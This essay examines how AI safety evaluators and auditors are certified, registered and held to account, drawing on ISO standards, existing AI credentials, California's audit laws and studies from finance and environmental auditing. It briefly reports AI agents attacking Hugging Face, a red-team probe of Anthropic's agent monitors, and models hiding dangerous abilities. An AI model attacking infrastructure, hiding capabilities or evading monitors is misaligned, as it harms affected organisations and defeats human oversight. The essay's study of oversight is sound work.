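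AI evaluation changes much faster than flying does. An airliner can stay in service for decades, and its crews can rehearse the same engine failure every year. Evaluators may receive a new model every few months, with different abilities and different signs that something is wrong. Drills based on last year's breaches will become dated, but pilots' contempt for the moon game suggests that generic exercises won't convince evaluators. The best compromise is probably to keep the same wording and authority for stopping a test, and write new technical scenarios for each model. Writing them takes skilled people away from other work, so a company under pressure may be tempted to reuse old scenarios.

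Accident data will help even less than in aviation, because there are few evaluation teams and companies don't publish all their accidents. A company would have to watch how its staff behave instead, including on ordinary nights when no examiner is present. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI developers should learn from disasters in other industries, and criticise the field for "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". A quarterly drill could easily become such a ritual, as briefings did in some cockpits. The company would find out only by comparing the drills with the logs of real tests, because a team may stop every staged breach and still let a real one continue overnight.

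## Examinations and certificates for AI safety work

A company can watch its own evaluators test a model, but its clients and regulators usually can't. They can rely on a certification instead, as long as its assessment resembles the job. Several organisations now sell credentials in AI ethics, governance, audit or safety. At least three of the four compared below rely on multiple-choice exams. None of the four appears to require candidates to show that they can test a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

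### How a sound certification is built

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for bodies that certify people. Its third edition, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026), defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results, so a candidate who can recite a procedure but can't carry it out isn't competent. It also defines the scope of a certification as the specific jobs, roles or functions that the holder can perform competently. A scope such as "lead evaluator for autonomous hacking tests" would be narrow enough for an examiner to check, while "AI safety expert" would be very broad.

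A certification body should find out what the job involves before it writes any exam questions. For an evaluator's certificate, it might interview and shadow twenty evaluators, list their tasks, and then ask a larger group how often each task comes up and how much harm a mistake could do. Both answers matter because an evaluator may read logs every day and halt a run only twice a year, but failing to halt one could be her worst mistake.

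Experts then turn the job analysis into an exam blueprint, which divides the marks among topics. Because candidates study what earns marks, the blueprint also influences what they learn. If questions on stopping and reporting a test carry 2% of the marks, a busy candidate can skip the topic and still pass.

The pass mark should separate people who can do the job from people who can't, and no fixed percentage does this for every test. A common way to set the mark is the Angoff method, named after the psychologist William Angoff. Experts picture a candidate who is only just competent and estimate her chance of answering each question correctly. If their average estimates for a five-question test are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, her expected score is 3.5 out of 5, so the pass mark is 70%. Harder questions would lower the pass mark.

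The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) tries out its exams before it sets a pass mark. According to IAPP's *Certification FAQs*, a board of experts reviews the statistics and each question, then decides how many a candidate must get right. Some versions of an exam are slightly harder than others, so IAPP converts the results to a scale from 100 to 500 on which 300 is always a pass.

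IAPP sets a pass mark for the total score but no minimum for any section. This is reasonable for general knowledge but risky for a duty that nobody may neglect. Suppose 10 of 100 questions concern stopping and reporting a test, and the pass mark is 70. A candidate who gets all ten wrong can still pass by answering 70 of the other 90 correctly. A body that certified evaluators could prevent this by requiring a minimum score on those ten.

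A written exam can't test whether someone would act in time. A draft of the new standard, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), allows practical and observational exams as well as written and oral ones. For evaluators, the practical exam could be a staged breach like those in team drills, except that each candidate would work alone.

The draft distinguishes validity, evidence that an assessment measures what it should, from reliability, the consistency of scores across times, places, versions and examiners. A practical exam for evaluators would probably be more valid than a written one but less reliable, because one examiner might accept a halt after five minutes while another considered it too late. Fixed time limits and a second examiner would reduce such disagreements but make the exam more expensive.

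Instructors who prepare candidates shouldn't know the exam questions. IAPP explains that it must separate its training staff from its certification staff to keep its accreditation. Without this separation, an organisation that sells both courses and exams could raise its pass rate by teaching the answers. Certification bodies also have to prevent cheating. PJLA (2026), an accreditation body, lists impersonation, unauthorised aids and hacking among the threats to consider in its slides on the new edition. It expects a clear justification from any certification body that doesn't supervise its exams in real time.

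Skills fade and jobs change, so a certification usually lasts only a few years. ISO's draft distinguishes recertification, which confirms that a holder is still competent, from surveillance, which monitors the holder's performance during the term. AI credentials often rely on hours of continuing education instead. An evaluator could complete these hours through webinars without anyone checking whether she had let a doubtful test run during the term.

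The fear of losing a certificate would affect that decision only if the issuer could find out about it, perhaps from an employer, an auditor or a complaint, and had a fair procedure for suspending or withdrawing the certificate. The 2026 standard has sections on complaints, suspension, withdrawal and appeals, but these only help if someone complains.

### Certifying people and certifying companies

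Anyone can issue a certificate, so employers may want to know who has checked the issuer. An accreditation body can assess an issuer against ISO/IEC 17024. TRECCERT, a certification company, announced that it was the first in the world to gain this accreditation from ANAB, an American accreditation body, for certificates that cover ISO/IEC 42001. TRECCERT lists job analysis, reliable exams, impartial procedures and continuing surveillance among the requirements for accreditation.

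ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures the organisation uses to manage its AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these systems, including the competence of their auditors. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to bodies that certify management systems of any kind. The British accreditation service, UKAS, has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001.

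An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company's management system met a general standard, but not that its models are safe or that the people supervising its tests know how to stop them. A company could earn the certificate without employing any certified evaluators, or fail the audit despite employing only certified evaluators because nobody had written down who was responsible for what.

### Four current credentials

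IEEE, an engineering association and standards body, offers a professional certification in AI ethics called CertifAIEd. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, launched the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) certificate with Northeastern University in October 2025 (Theimer 2025, *Introducing TAISE*).

ISACA, an association for IT auditors, awards the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) certification. ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified* gives the conditions for earning and keeping it. IAPP's *AIGP Exam* covers the AI Governance Professional (AIGP) certification, on which Kalkar and colleagues modelled their proposed credential for evaluators.

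| | IEEE CertifAIEd | TAISE | AAIA | AIGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | One year's work experience with AI, plus a course | Course and exam sold together | An active IT audit qualification, or an accepted audit or accounting one | None listed |
| Exam | Format not stated | 60 multiple-choice questions in two hours, open-book and unsupervised; 80% to pass | 90 multiple-choice questions in two and a half hours | 100 multiple-choice questions in two and three-quarter hours |
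| Practical assessment | None described | None; the course includes exercises | None described | None; some questions use scenarios |
| Renewal | Every three years | None described | Ten hours of AI-related education a year | Every two years, with 20 education credits and a fee or membership |
| Intended for | Risk, legal, HR and quality staff, developers, policymakers | Developers, security architects, compliance staff, auditors, managers | IT auditors and advisers | People who govern the development and use of AI |

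AAIA comes closest to the work of an outside auditor. Candidates must already hold an audit or accounting qualification, so most have probably learned how to gather evidence and deal with a reluctant client. They must also follow ISACA's code of ethics. But ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* lists governance and risk as a third of the exam, and an ISACA brochure confirms that every question is multiple choice. An experienced financial auditor could therefore pass without having read an AI agent's logs.

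TAISE has "safety" in its title, and its ten modules include threats to AI models and incident response, which are useful subjects for someone who builds safeguards. However, the exam has only six questions on each module, and candidates take it unsupervised. Someone could have an AI model answer all 60 questions, and the Cloud Security Alliance would be unlikely to find out. The programme is closer to a course certificate with a test at the end than to a certification, though Theimer calls it both.

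Accreditation may not cover every credential an organisation sells. IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* lists four privacy certifications that ANAB has accredited under the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024, and AIGP isn't one of them.

The four credentials may still suit the jobs their issuers designed them for. A company lawyer deciding which rules apply to a hiring tool could learn a lot from the AIGP syllabus. But an AI developer shouldn't cite any of the four as evidence that its evaluators can tell whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability, or that they would stop a test that went wrong.

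None of the issuers appears to have published data on how certificate holders behave at work. IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification* claims that teams with this kind of training tend to be more proactive, identify risks during development and ask harder questions earlier, but it gives no figures and no comparison with other teams. IAPP reports that more than 41,000 people hold its certifications, which is evidence of demand. IEEE publishes a register of its certified professionals, so a researcher could find some of them and compare their conduct with that of similar uncertified colleagues.

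### Proposals for auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a programme that would be closer to evaluators' work. Its foundational tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add specialist endorsements in capability evaluation, alignment, control, information security, cybersecurity or biosecurity. Alignment is about whether a system pursues the goals its developers intended, and control is about whether safeguards would hold if it didn't.

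The endorsements would be useful because few people have all these skills. A person who can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen may know little about protecting the model from theft. A lead auditor could use the endorsements to see what expertise a team lacks.

Organisations could earn accreditation through credentialed staff and systems for managing quality, and governments might require accreditation for some purchases. People without accreditation could still take limited roles, such as technical analysis. This would let newcomers gain experience, which matters in a field with few qualified auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends extra training for graduate students, postdocs and professors, many of whom already have the technical skills and could do audits for additional income.

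Evaluators come from machine learning, biology, security and policy, so employers can't easily compare their backgrounds. A good credential would help. ISO points out that certification can compensate for such differences in education and training. A shared credential could also help colleagues who trained in different places know what to expect of one another.

A certification body might reward the wrong things. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of people to pursue a measure once it becomes a target, even at the expense of what it was meant to measure. If examiners give marks for filling in a form about a test's permitted scope, candidates will learn to fill in the form but may not learn to notice when the agent leaves that scope.

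Exam content can also become outdated. Standards bodies take years to revise a standard, while AI capabilities can change within months. A three-year certificate earned in November 2023 would still be valid in October 2026, though the exam couldn't have covered agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends keeping the goals stable and letting the methods change. Examiners could rewrite their scenarios for each new model, as evaluation teams would for their drills.

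Too much flexibility could let companies shop around for an auditor who would approve of what they were already doing. One measure of quality in *Frontier AI Auditing*, whether auditors who see the same evidence reach similar conclusions, might help to detect this. Suppose a certification body gave the same logs to 20 certified and 20 uncertified auditors. If 18 of the certified auditors found a planted breach but only 11 of the others did, the certificate would help employers decide whom to hire. If both groups found the breach equally often, employers would have little reason to pay for certification.

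### The British roadmap and what followed

The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market when it published its roadmap in September 2025. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) reports that the government set out three possible ways to assure the quality of these companies' work. The government decided to begin with the people who do the work because, as the law firm Wiggin (2025) explains, it thought the market was too young for general requirements for certifying organisations.

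According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a consortium was meant to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a competency framework, and a certification and accreditation scheme for professionals. In a summary of its commitments, the UK government also promised a fund for developing new assurance methods.

The consortium began work in June 2026, led by BCS, the professional body for IT. Its members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, its initial term is one year. BCS's *AI assurance* lists what the consortium should produce in that time: a skills framework, a voluntary code with a registration process, requirements for access to information, and recommendations on data standards and on building the profession.

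Access to information could matter as much as the skills framework. An auditor may know which logs would reveal a breach, but this won't help if the company refuses to show them to her.

The consortium is defining the skills before anyone designs an exam, which fits the experience of other industries. For *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, spoke to experts in fields including aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. It found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, because examiners need settled standards to assess people against. CDEI still recommended starting discussions early, so that certification could develop alongside the standards.

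This order will take time, and companies will be hiring evaluators before an exam exists. The framework may also be too general for them. AI assurance includes checking hiring software and medical tools as well as frontier models, and a syllabus that suited the whole market might look much like AIGP's. One way to avoid this would be a foundation with specialist endorsements, as in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

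### When careful people are more likely to get certified

Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, of whom 40 already report near misses and 60 don't. It offers a voluntary certificate. Of the 40 who report, 30 earn it, as do 15 of the other 60, and nobody changes their behaviour.

| | Report near misses | Don't report | Share reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 30 | 15 | 67% |
| Not certified | 10 | 45 | 18% |
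| All staff | 40 | 60 | 40% |

Certified staff are more than three times as likely as uncertified staff to report near misses, and the issuer could truthfully advertise this. But the company's overall reporting rate was 40% before the certificate and is still 40%, so the whole difference is a selection effect.

A real effect would be hard to see in such figures. Suppose the course persuaded 5 of the 15 certified staff who don't report to start reporting. The reporting rate among certified staff would rise to 78% (35 of 45), which is 60 percentage points above the rate for everyone else, but the course would account for only 11 of those points. It would raise the rate across the company by 5 points.

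Cost and ambition can both affect who gets certified. A non-member of IEEE pays $1,448 for the exam and a self-study course, so people whose employers will pay are more likely to take it, and those employers may already care more about safety than others do. Ambitious staff may also collect certificates whether or not they are careful, which would weaken the link between certification and good conduct.

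An employer can still benefit from selection. If it hired only certified people from a population like this one, about 67% of its recruits would report near misses, compared with 40% if it hired at random.

This benefit would disappear if certification became compulsory. If all 100 staff had to earn the certificate and the course changed nobody, certified staff would report at 40%, the same rate as before. A government that made a voluntary certificate mandatory because its holders behaved better could therefore see no improvement in behaviour.

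### Ethics in the securities exam

A change to an American exam for investment advisers let researchers study the effect of a credential's content with much less selection bias. According to MIT Sloan, the North American Securities Administrators Association designs the exam, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority administers it. In 2010 the association shifted part of the exam's coverage from rules and ethics to technical material. The ethics questions covered an adviser's duty to put clients' interests before her own.

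*Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who had passed the two versions. Among advisers with the same employer, in the same location and year, those who had passed the version with more rules and ethics were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct. As a hypothetical example, if 4 in 100 advisers who passed the technical version committed misconduct, 3 in 100 of those who passed the other version would have done so.

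The design is persuasive because both groups held the same qualification. The version a candidate took depended mainly on when she entered the profession, so careful people had little opportunity to choose the version with more ethics. The researchers also compared colleagues in the same place and year, so they did not mistake a badly run branch or a market crash for an effect of the exam.

The researchers also had far more data than is available in AI safety. Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019) reports that they studied nearly 1.2 million advisers and financial representatives. Kowaleski said that earlier researchers had struggled to observe both training and later behaviour. This is easier in finance because American regulators keep records of advisers' exams, customer disputes and disciplinary cases.

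Kowaleski and colleagues concluded that the change affected what advisers considered acceptable, not only which rules they knew or who entered the profession. They inferred this from advisers' behaviour, since disciplinary records contain no direct evidence of beliefs. Sutherland told MIT Sloan that ethics training can increase the value people place on their reputation and the psychological burden of misconduct.

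The exam was multiple choice, so a written test can apparently be linked to better conduct years later, even if it can't measure that conduct during the exam. Candidates probably study what the exam covers and remember some of it. A body that certified AI evaluators should therefore consider carefully how many marks to give to questions about stopping and reporting tests, even if it can't afford a practical exam.

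But advisers who passed the exam before 2010 had also started their careers earlier than those who passed later, many of them before the 2008 financial crisis, so they had more experience in any given year. Matching advisers by employer, location and year doesn't remove this difference, so researchers have to account for experience in other ways. The study also compared two versions of an established exam, so it can't show how much would change if an occupation introduced its first exam.

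A similar study of AI evaluators would be difficult. There is no public record of their misconduct, and the field has not yet agreed on what counts as misconduct. A client who loses money to a dishonest adviser can complain, but outsiders may never learn that an evaluator allowed a doubtful test to go ahead. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in misconduct from 4% to 3%, a researcher would need more than 5,000 people in each group. BCS estimates that the entire British AI assurance workforce is about 12,500 people, and probably few of them evaluate frontier models.

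The study also compared individual advisers and didn't measure office norms. If advisers who had studied more ethics persuaded their colleagues to behave better, the difference within each office would shrink or disappear, and the exam would seem to have had less effect than it did. Comparing colleagues can therefore miss the spread of better habits through an office, which is the kind of change a credential for AI safety staff should produce.

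Advisers who had passed the version of the exam with more ethics were also more likely to leave an employer during a scandal, and these departures predicted future scandals. If certified evaluators behaved the same way, they would tend to gather at careful companies and leave careless ones with fewer people willing to stop a test. A regulator who tracked their resignations might get an early warning about a company, but only after it had lost the staff most likely to object.

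## Codes of conduct, registers and audit oversight

A new evaluator may pass a good exam and then work for years under standards that have little force. A code of conduct that her employer only asks her to read is the weakest. A public promise is stronger because other people can point out when someone breaks it, and a register is stronger still if its keeper can remove people from it. Inspection, in which an outsider checks the work itself, is the strongest. AI evaluation has several public promises and a few registers that haven't opened yet, but almost no inspection. Evidence from other industries supports inspection most and codes least.

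### A code that people only read

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has a code of ethics that asks its members to avoid harm, be honest and respect privacy. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested its effect in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about dilemmas at work, on subjects such as collecting users' data and reporting problems. Telling some participants to consider the code had no observable effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

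The experiment could have missed a small effect. If the 168 participants had been in two equal groups, comparing their responses to a single story would reliably have detected only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more. But there were 11 stories, so a large effect would probably have shown up in at least one of them.

The participants answered right after reading the code, whereas candidates for the securities exam had to learn its ethics material well enough to earn marks. A developer also can't learn from reading the ACM code whether her colleagues follow it or would think worse of her for ignoring it.

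A code of conduct can be useful even if reading it doesn't change anyone's behaviour, because a disciplinary panel needs a written standard to judge people against. The British consortium's planned code could have some force if people can lose their registration with the consortium. A panel would currently struggle to judge an AI evaluator. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes a field without shared definitions of independence or conflict of interest, in which many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies they might evaluate.

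### Promises by evaluators and developers

AEF-1, the standard that SecureBio works to, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency when outsiders evaluate a model. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published it in December 2025. Kalkar and colleagues cite it on two common problems: developers withhold information, and they set deadlines too short for evaluators to be confident in their results. Evaluators can point to the standard when they negotiate contracts, but it doesn't certify their competence, and a developer can look for an evaluator who asks for less.

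In their letter of September 2026, the evaluators make similar demands of the developers. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the signatories want AI companies to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control of their reports and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggest that each company admit several evaluation groups and give them the same access as its own safety employees. If several groups examine the same model, each takes a greater risk by leaving out a bad result, because another may publish it.

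In the same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman made a similar commitment for OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two earlier engagements of this kind. In March 2026 one member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

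Neither engagement shows what a permanent arrangement would be like. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions affected the conclusions. Serious problems that the developer left unresolved would go to its board, and eventually to a government body. They also suggest cooling-off periods, which limit how soon an evaluator can move to another job. These might reduce the risk of cultural capture that Edwards described, though evaluators could still become friends with the staff they work with.

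The pledges have since run into problems. Anthropic agreed with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice, but Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings already threaten the evaluators' independence. They also question the quality of evaluations that companies arrange with limited time and information. A promise to admit evaluators has little force if the company controls what they see and what they tell the public.

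AI companies already used outside assessors at their own discretion before these pledges. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice at the forum's member companies, treats such assessments as a complement to internal teams' work "where appropriate".

The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is similarly loose. It calls for outside auditors or evaluators but, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter entry rules, but she is right that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

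### California's register of auditors

AB 1405 will turn some of these expectations into law in California. From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An AI auditor is a person, partnership or corporation that assesses AI on behalf of a third party, so a developer's own safety staff probably won't have to register. Firms that only measure whether a model can break into a server may also fall outside the law, because they test the model rather than the company's controls.

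The public register will list each auditor's certifications and accreditations, the California laws it audits under, and a description of its services in up to 500 words. The auditor must also submit a standard operating procedure, from which it may redact trade secrets. The procedure must refer to the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable. A notice on the register will state that California doesn't endorse the auditors it lists.

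After an audit, the auditor must give the company a signed report covering the scope, the results, the supporting evidence and any gaps in access. The auditor must keep its records for ten years. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the report, so outsiders may know a lot about an auditor's methods without knowing anything about its findings.

A registered auditor can't have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and can't audit a system it materially helped to design or operate. But reasonable payment from the audited company doesn't count as a conflict. Licensed accountants can meet the independence requirements by following their own profession's rules.

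Legislators weakened the rules on auditors moving to and from the companies they audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes a draft that would have barred auditors from accepting a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

The final law bans an individual from seeking, negotiating for or accepting a job with the company only while she is taking part in the audit, so she can start negotiating the day after she finishes. The law also keeps a narrower version of the ban on auditing a recent employer. An audit firm can't assign someone who, during the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit or took a material part in it. An engineer who built a developer's monitoring tools would have to wait a year before auditing them,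 while someone who had worked in its sales department probably wouldn't.

An auditor who hopes to join a developer has a reason to be lenient, and the final law only makes her wait a few weeks or months to ask for the job. But the pool of evaluators is small, and a one-year ban might have deterred some of them from ever taking up auditing. Legislators could have kept a ban only for lead auditors, who have the most influence over the findings.

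AB 1405 requires an audit firm to make sure that its team collectively has the necessary knowledge and skills, but nobody on the team has to pass an exam. The Government Operations Agency can adopt further standards on competence, so it could require an exam later. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed the draft partly because AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards and a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct. The final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards, but only where appropriate ones exist.

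Any violation is grounds for removal from the register and referral to the state's attorney general, though the auditor first gets a chance to correct or contest it. Members of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website, and audit firms can't retaliate against employees who do so. Investigations start with such a report, which is a serious weakness. If an auditor tones down a finding, probably only her colleagues and the audited company will know, and the company has no reason to complain.

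### Verification organisations and the expert group

California enacted SB 813 alongside AB 1405. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must arrange by January 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems and models. These organisations must demonstrate expertise in risk assessment and identify their metrics and methods. Once designated, they will report annually to the agency and the legislature. The scheme is voluntary, and no developer has to hire a designated organisation, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

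An earlier version of the bill gave developers a strong reason to seek certification. If someone had sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise. This presumption, which legislators dropped, would also have given developers a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Connecticut is trying a milder incentive in a pilot with up to five verification organisations. Kalkar and colleagues report that companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

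Governor Gavin Newsom then shortened the timetable. His September 2026 executive order requires the agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and to complete key work on the auditor register by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

The order also asked a group of experts for stronger proposals, which the governor released on 18 November 2026. The experts want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that California would license verification organisations and could revoke the licences of any that lost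 their independence or technical expertise. The experts also want the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, instead of letting AI companies hire them. The proposals would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

These are only recommendations, and legislators can't introduce bills based on them until December. Adopting the proposal on assignment would address a conflict of interest that AB 1405 leaves in place.

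### What Illinois and Europe require

Illinois has gone further than California on auditing by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer.

In Europe, developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to have "adequately qualified" independent outsiders evaluate their models, with some exceptions, such as when a developer has searched early and found nobody suitable. The code's examples of relevant expertise include a doctorate, the design of a widely used evaluation method, and three years of applied experience. These are reasonable signs of technical skill but don't show whether someone would report an unwelcome result.

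| Rule | Who must comply | What evaluators or auditors need |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Anyone offering covered audits, from 2029 | Registration, independence and a team with the necessary skills |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that want to be designated | Expertise, independence and documented methods |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | Competence and financial independence |
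| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Adequate qualifications and independence |

None of the four rules requires evaluators to pass an exam, and they leave much of the meaning of "independent" to be settled in practice. The lack of clarity about independence is older than AI auditing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk management standards generally call for independent review but offer little guidance on how to secure it.

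Article 4 of the EU's AI Act originally obliged companies that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". This duty took effect in February 2025, and that November the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage literacy. The original duty didn't require a certificate, and it applied to office workers using a chatbot as much as to people testing a frontier model, so it was never likely to have much effect on the norms of safety teams.

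### Named managers in British finance

British financial regulators hold individuals responsible more firmly than any of these AI rules do. The UK created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime after the 2008 financial crisis and an interest-rate-rigging scandal. It began with banks in 2016 and later covered insurers and most other financial firms.

A senior manager needs a regulator's approval before she starts the job, and a written statement sets out her responsibilities. Regulators can penalise her personally if the firm breaks a rule in her area and she failed to take the steps they could reasonably expect of someone in her position. The firm must also certify at least once a year that less senior staff who could do significant harm, such as financial advisers, are fit for their jobs. Nearly all staff must follow basic conduct rules, which include acting with integrity and being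 open with regulators. Before filling the more responsible posts, firms must ask for references covering the past six years, so a new employer can learn of past misconduct.

Regulators can also penalise the head of a company. In 2018 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a colleague. He kept his job, so staff at Barclays may have drawn mixed conclusions about how safe it was to speak up.

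The Financial Conduct Authority's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* (2019) found that senior managers at banks had become clearer about what they were accountable for. But many firms were unsure how to measure their own culture and hadn't explained how the conduct rules applied to people's jobs. In an AI company, a rule about acting with "due care" would have the same weakness unless someone told evaluators that it covers stopping a test that has gone out of scope.

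In the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime was improving individual behaviour. This is weak evidence because the firms were answering their own supervisor. The people best placed to answer were also often senior managers, who are personally accountable for conduct at their firms and so have a reason to report improvement. Regulators had tightened the rules on bonuses and imposed large fines over the same years, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

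Records of conduct would be more convincing evidence. The regime applied to banks more than three years before it applied to most investment firms, so a researcher could compare changes in misconduct between the two groups over that period. Staff surveys could show whether people had come to expect different behaviour from their colleagues.

An AI company could adopt the clearest part of the regime without waiting for a law by naming one manager responsible for each high-risk test and telling every evaluator who that is. Evaluators would know whom to call, even at night, and the manager couldn't later claim to have thought someone else was deciding. But managers might concentrate on proving that they had taken reasonable steps, and evaluators might then spend time completing forms to protect their managers when they should be reading the logs.

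### Why auditors soften their findings

Most AI auditors will depend on the companies they audit, whatever register they appear on. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI auditing could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business. Before the 2008 crisis, bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

An honest evaluation firm can face financial pressure to soften a harsh report. Suppose a firm expects to earn $1.2 million from a developer over the next three years, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that work from 10% to 40%. The harsh report would then cost the firm $360,000 on average (30% of $1.2 million). Softening the report would cost it $5 million in lost business if anyone found out, but at a 2% chance of discovery, the average cost is $100,000. On these invented figures, the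 firm does better financially by softening the report.

Evaluators who take no fee still depend on AI companies for access to models, and Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with those companies. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model without permission may lose their access or face legal threats. Developers' own staff can lose their jobs, as in the disputed dismissals at OpenAI.

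An auditor may also soften a finding without meaning to. Kalkar and colleagues cite research showing that experts' interests and commitments can influence what they notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it. An evaluator who finds an ambiguous log entry in a friendly client's system may sincerely decide that it is harmless. She would probably pass an ethics exam, and she wouldn't think she was breaking a code. The accreditation that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes would help clients identify skilled auditors, but accredited auditors would still depend on clients for future contracts.

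### A trial that changed who paid the auditors

Environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same conflict of interest. Industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors needed the regulator's approval to do this work, so they already held a credential.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half the plants continued as before. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

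- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent technical staff repeated some of the auditor's measurements, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they had picked a convenient number. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the limit.

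The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, with the largest fall among the heaviest polluters. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, so plants had reason to fear a truthful report. An honest audit of an AI company would achieve less if nobody had the power to act on it.

The trial bears directly on the value of credentials because some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully when the researchers had assigned and paid them than when the plant had. The same people, with the same training and official approval, behaved differently depending on who hired them and whether anyone would check their work, so neither selection nor a lack of skill can explain the difference.

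The new system therefore improved auditors' conduct without clearly changing their norms. An auditor who had come to see honest measurement as normal would presumably have measured honestly at every plant. Auditors might eventually develop such a norm if every plant moved to the new system and they saw their competitors reporting honestly too, but the trial was too short and too small to test this.

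The changes were made together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. In the calculation above, central assignment would remove the $360,000 cost of a harsh report, since the developer would no longer choose whom to rehire. Repeating the tests would raise the chance of exposure, and if that chance rose from 2% to 20%, the average cost of softening a report would rise from $100,000 to $1 million. On those figures, either change alone would make an honest report cost the auditor less than a softened one, but a regulator who could afford only one would want to know which works better in practice.

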